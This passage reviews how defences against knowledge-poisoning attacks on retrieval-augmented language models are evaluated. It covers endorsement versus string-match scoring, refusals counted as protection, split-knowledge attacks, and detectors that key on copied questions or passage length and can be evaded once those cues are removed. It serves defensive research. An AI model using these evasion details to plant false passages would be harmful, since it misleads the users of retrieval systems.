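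Counting only the attacks that TrustRAG stopped in the first test would credit it with stopping a third of the attacks. Dahal and Xiong criticise the attack success rate (ASR) in general on these grounds, but that goes too far, because subtracting the ASR with a defence from the ASR without it gives $N$, which is correctly zero here. However, the subtraction does not show that 40 of the 100 answers changed.

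Even without an attack, 17 of the HotpotQA responses contained the attacker's answer, and TrustRAG raised this to 29. Dahal and Xiong also calculate $N + H$, which measures how far a defence narrows the gap between poisoned and clean responses. TrustRAG narrowed this gap from 43 points to 31, but only because more of its clean responses contained the attacker's answer. Dahal and Xiong therefore advise against using $N + H$ alone.

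### Mentioning an answer and endorsing it

All of these counts come from string matching, which treats an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the response, even in a sentence like "one source claims Fuji, but this is wrong". Dahal and Xiong reviewed the 40 HotpotQA responses that TrustRAG had changed. They confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the response mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it.

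They then had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response endorsed the attacker's answer. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of 100 under both rules. KeywordAgg is their adaptation of RobustRAG's keyword voting, and the caution prompt warns the model about unreliable evidence.

| Dataset and poisoned passages | Scoring rule | No defence | KeywordAgg | Caution prompt | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
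| HotpotQA, 1 | String match | 60 | 60 | 72 | 60 |
| HotpotQA, 1 | Endorsement | 35 | 34 | 61 | 11 |
| Natural Questions, 1 | String match | 64 | 42 | 70 | 46 |
| Natural Questions, 1 | Endorsement | 42 | 20 | 55 | 7 |
| HotpotQA, 5 | String match | 96 | 91 | 94 | 32 |
| HotpotQA, 5 | Endorsement | 77 | 58 | 76 | 9 |
| Natural Questions, 5 | String match | 92 | 82 | 92 | 14 |
| Natural Questions, 5 | Endorsement | 59 | 47 | 65 | 2 |

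With one poisoned passage on HotpotQA, TrustRAG appears useless when attack success is scored by string matching, but is clearly the best defence when it is scored by endorsement. On Natural Questions, TrustRAG ranks second under string matching and first under endorsement. With one poisoned passage, the caution prompt made the attack more successful under both scoring rules.

The table leaves out responses that the judge marked as uncertain, but this omission doesn't explain TrustRAG's lead. On Natural Questions with one poisoned passage, 11 of TrustRAG's responses were uncertain. Even if all 11 endorsed the attacker's answer, its total would be 18, still below KeywordAgg's 20.

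Dahal and Xiong also compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 100 responses, many of them deliberately chosen because they were difficult. The judge gave a definite verdict on endorsement in 69 cases and agreed with the human label in 64 of them. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), which also counts only endorsements as successes, reports 98% accuracy for its judge in a manual review of 150 randomly chosen cases.

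Using a language model as the judge doesn't by itself solve the problem. In *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026), replacing string matching with a language-model judge left the ranking of the defences unchanged. However, although the judge could recognise different wordings of an answer, it still counted any response that included the attacker's answer as a successful attack.

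### Refusals counted as protection

A defence can also lower the ASR by answering fewer questions. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, a master's thesis by He (2026), tests every combination of three defence layers on a system that answers questions about UK building standards. One layer checks the finished answer against its cited evidence. Every combination that included this layer refused 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions, and accuracy without an attack fell by as much as 74 percentage points.

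Most of these combinations met the thesis's target for a low ASR. Yet in the main experiment, the checking layer only found that it couldn't confirm an answer, never that the answer contradicted its evidence. Another layer removed every document missing from an approved list, with no measurable loss of accuracy in the configuration used. It didn't judge the content of the documents either, so its low ASR also doesn't show whether it can recognise poison.

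A defence that refuses to answer when it detects possible poisoning turns a false-answer attack into a denial-of-service attack. Refusing may be the right choice for fire-safety rules, where a wrong value is dangerous, but an attacker who wanted to suppress the answer would still have succeeded.

Counting refusals separately doesn't show whether the remaining answers are useful. Dahal and Xiong tried to measure this on 200 unpoisoned questions per dataset. The judge could not decide whether TrustRAG's answer was correct for 147 of the questions from HotpotQA and 139 from Natural Questions, compared with 80 and 66 without a defence. TrustRAG's answers were long, with a median of about 170 words, and many did not clearly commit to one answer. The study therefore doesn't settle how TrustRAG affects ordinary users, although its low endorsement rate is good evidence that it resists the attacker's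 answer.

### False answers that need an honest passage

A single poisoned passage was enough for most of PoisonedRAG's successes. Dahal and Xiong took the 96 HotpotQA questions on which the attack had succeeded with five poisoned passages and tested each passage without the other four. For every question, at least one passage still produced the attacker's answer.

The split-knowledge test is designed to find attacks in which the planted passage is meant to produce the false answer only when the model combines it with a genuine passage already in the corpus. Suppose the question asks where a film's director was born. A genuine passage names the director, and the planted one gives a false birthplace for that person without mentioning the film. InceptionRAG also divides a false claim between two passages, but its attacker plants both.

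Dahal and Xiong checked that an answer depends on the combination of two passages by running the model with both, with each one alone and with neither, keeping the other retrieved passages the same. In a strict case, the attacker's answer appears only when both passages are present.

Of 311 HotpotQA questions, 27 produced the attacker's answer, and only 7 of those were strict cases. In 17 of the 27, the planted passage was enough without the genuine one. The retriever returned both passages for only 149 questions, and even among these, only about 5% were strict cases. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, there were none. The test is more useful for diagnosing how an attack works than as evidence of a serious new threat.

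Under string matching, TrustRAG stopped 6 of the 7 strict cases but increased total attack successes from 27 to 37. Some of the added cases may again be mentions rather than endorsements.

This study's main tests are also limited to 100 questions per dataset, and groups of ten questions share planted passages, so the questions are not fully independent. The defences are adapted to a common test system, so the results do not directly measure the original TrustRAG and RobustRAG.

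### Good ranking with a useless threshold

Many defences give each passage, or each set of retrieved passages, a suspicion score and act if the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers often summarise such a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned item scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, with ties counted as half:

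$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{poison}} > s_{\text{clean}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_{\text{poison}} = s_{\text{clean}})$$

An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. Suppose three poisoned passages score 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, and three genuine ones score 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. The AUROC is 1 because every poisoned passage scores higher than every genuine one, but a system that removes only passages scoring above 0.5 misses all three poisoned ones.

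Dahal and Xiong found a case in which both the ranking and the threshold failed. Their detector measures the gap between the retrieval scores of the top five passages and makes the system abstain if the gap is unusually large. They set the threshold to flag about 1% of clean questions. On HotpotQA with one poisoned passage, the detector caught 59 of the 60 successful attacks. With five poisoned passages, it caught none of the 96 successful attacks, and its AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.46.

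The detector probably failed because a poisoned passage stands out only when compared with genuine ones. When the attack used five poisoned passages, they filled the top five results for every question, leaving no genuine passages for comparison. The detector also failed when Mistral-7B was the answering model, with detections falling from 78 of 80 attacks to none of 100.

Other detectors have the opposite weakness. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that looks for the same answer in several retrieved passages. It works less well when fewer passages are poisoned. A test with only one attack budget can therefore make either kind of detector look nearly perfect or nearly worthless.

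Kumar and Sahaym trained their own classifier to score passages, partly by length, and tested it on a medical corpus where every poisoned passage was shorter than almost all genuine ones. The classifier made no errors. They then added incoherent filler to the poisoned passages to match the lengths. AUROC fell only to 0.953, meaning the classifier still usually ranked poisoned passages as more suspicious than genuine ones, but at its normal threshold it missed 98.6% of them.

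The next table compares this on Natural Questions with RAGuard, a filter that Cheng and colleagues published in 2025. The filter flags passages with unusual perplexity or an unusual similarity to the question. It is unrelated to the RAGuard defence described earlier, which was also led by Kumar.

| Detector and test | AUROC | Miss rate at its own threshold | False-positive rate there | Miss rate at 5% false positives |
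|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier, original lengths | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Trained classifier, matched lengths | 0.953 | 0.986 | 0.000 | 0.321 |
| RAGuard, question copied into passage | 0.953 | 0.191 | 0.065 | 0.216 |
| RAGuard, copied question removed | 0.758 | 0.763 | 0.061 | 0.796 |

Two rows have an AUROC of 0.953, but the miss rates at the detectors' own thresholds are 0.986 and 0.191. The last column shows whether a new threshold would help. Accepting 5% false positives would cut the miss rate to 0.321 for the classifier with matched lengths, but the rate would still be 0.796 for RAGuard without the copied question, because the ranking itself has deteriorated.

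The classifier failed because it had learned to treat short passages as poison. When Kumar and Sahaym removed length from its inputs and repeated the matched-length test, its miss rate fell from 0.988 to 0.026.

### Detectors that recognise how the test was built

For RAGuard's two rows, Kumar and Sahaym tested PoisonedRAG's original passages with and without the copied question, changing nothing else. Removing the question raised RAGuard's miss rate from 0.191 to 0.763, while the retriever still returned 93% of the passages for their target questions.

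The second figure matters because a passage that no longer reaches the model shouldn't count as evading the detector. It probably overstates how many passages would still reach the model in a larger system, because the corpus had only 24,295 documents and the retriever returned ten. In Zou and colleagues' test on the full corpus, more than half of such payloads missed the top five.

A detector that checked only for the copied question caught all the original passages with a false-positive rate of 2.5%, outperforming RAGuard. On the medical corpus, a detector that only counted words made no errors. Near-perfect results on these tests therefore don't show that a defence recognises false content.

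Many published results share the problem. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 defence evaluations:

| How the evaluation built its poison | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG passages that verifiably contain the target question | 8 |
| No copied question, but a telltale length or repeated text | 5 |
| Neither of these cues | 2 |
| Impossible to determine from what the authors published | 6 |

In one of the five, the poisoned passages had 119 to 162 words and all the genuine ones had 100, so word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.999. Twelve of the 21 evaluations don't report a false-positive rate at the threshold the defence uses, and only one reports a ranking measure such as AUROC.

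*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is among the few papers to run such a control on their own defence. Its three layers cut ASR on Natural Questions from 79% to 1% with the standard poisoned passages. When the passages lacked the copied question and the formatting that the first layer looks for, ASR was 62% with the defence and 56% without it.

TrustRAG was much less sensitive to the copied question. Kumar and Sahaym ran its released code on the original passages, and it removed 99.6% of the poison with the question and 98.0% without it. TrustRAG relies on the similarity between PoisonedRAG's five passages. That similarity also results from how the attack was built, and removing the question doesn't test TrustRAG's reliance on it. When the filter received only the retriever's top five passages, with the question included, it deleted all of them for 84 of 100 questions, so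 a removal rate close to 100% can mean that the system has no evidence left.

A filter can also be designed around the attack used to test it. Sung and colleagues tried rejecting documents that contain nearly all of a question's words. This blocked every document containing the full question, but they note that this is not evidence of a broadly effective detector. When the poisoned documents contained only four words from the question, at least one still reached the top ten for 78% of SciFact queries.

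Without an attack, the same rule lowered retrieval quality (nDCG) from 0.465 to 0.440 on SciFact and from 0.267 to 0.134 on NFCorpus. The drop was probably larger on NFCorpus because its queries are so short that many relevant documents contain all their words. The copied-question filter that Jung and colleagues tested barely affected accuracy, but they used datasets with longer questions.

Kumar and Sahaym's own evidence is also limited. Each test uses 40 questions, one retriever and no reranker, and the four corpora have 21,000 to 33,530 documents. They wrote their own versions of seven published defences, and also ran the released code only for TrustRAG's first stage and a filter called RAGDefender. In 15 of the 16 combinations of corpus and attack, they generated the poison themselves from published templates. The RAGuard comparison is stronger evidence because it uses PoisonedRAG's original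 passages, although the RAGuard code is still their reconstruction.

One proposed check is to look for copied questions and unusual lengths in any poison set before running a defence. Across the four corpora tested, this check indicated where detectors would look perfect. For individual combinations of corpus, attack and defence, it pointed in the wrong direction in 40 of 90 cases, so it can give reason to doubt a benchmark but can't be used to predict how well a particular defence will perform.

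### What an evaluation has to report

Evaluators should record each question's response under all four conditions and classify it as a correct answer, an endorsement of the attacker's answer, a refusal or another error. They can then count the failures that the defence prevents and introduces. For refusal attacks, the important figure is the number of correct answers the defence restores, because a defence that replaces the attacker's refusal with its own still leaves the question unanswered.

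The number of questions limits what the record can show. For a matched comparison of $n$ independent questions, the standard error of the net reduction is approximately

$$\text{SE}(N) = \sqrt{\frac{P + J - N^2}{n}}$$

If a defence prevents errors on 20% of 100 questions and introduces errors on another 20%, the standard error of the net change is 6.3 percentage points and the 95% margin is about ±12 points. Dahal and Xiong's interval for TrustRAG runs from −12 to 13 points, so their result is compatible with a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. Narrowing the margin to ±3 points would take about 1,700 questions.

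A detector's results should include its miss rate and its false-positive rate at a threshold chosen before the test. Kumar and Sahaym recommend comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate, since any detector can miss fewer attacks by blocking more. The threshold also needs checking on new clean data, because one filter that they set to flag 1% of genuine passages flagged 10.3%.

Even a 1% rate can be costly. If errors are independent and the system screens ten genuine passages per question, it will wrongly flag at least one for 9.6% of questions. Poison is also much rarer in normal use than in most tests. If a share $\pi$ of the screened passages is poisoned, the share of alarms that are correct is

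$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,(1-\text{FNR})}{\pi\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

A detector that catches every poisoned passage and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones has a precision of 92% when one passage in ten is poisoned, but only 9% when one in a thousand is. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, found a similar drop in one detector's precision, from 89.3% to 7.0%, as the proportion of harmful inputs went from one in ten to one in a thousand.

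An evaluation should describe the poisoned passages in as much detail as the defence. It should state whether the passages contain the question, how their lengths compare with genuine text and how many the attacker inserts. It should vary that number from one to k. It should also remove at least two suspected cues in separate tests, since length mattered most on the medical corpus and the copied question on the financial one. After each change, the researchers should check that the passages still reach the top-k and still carry the false claim.

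Finally, researchers should publish the full responses so that others can rescore them. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's software saved only the first line of KeywordAgg's answers. Scoring the complete answers raised the number of successful attacks on HotpotQA from 23 to 60 with one poisoned passage, and from 26 to 91 with five. Kumar and Sahaym withdrew every numerical result from an earlier version of their paper after a code audit found, among other errors, that a baseline had been fitted to the evaluation data using the correct labels.
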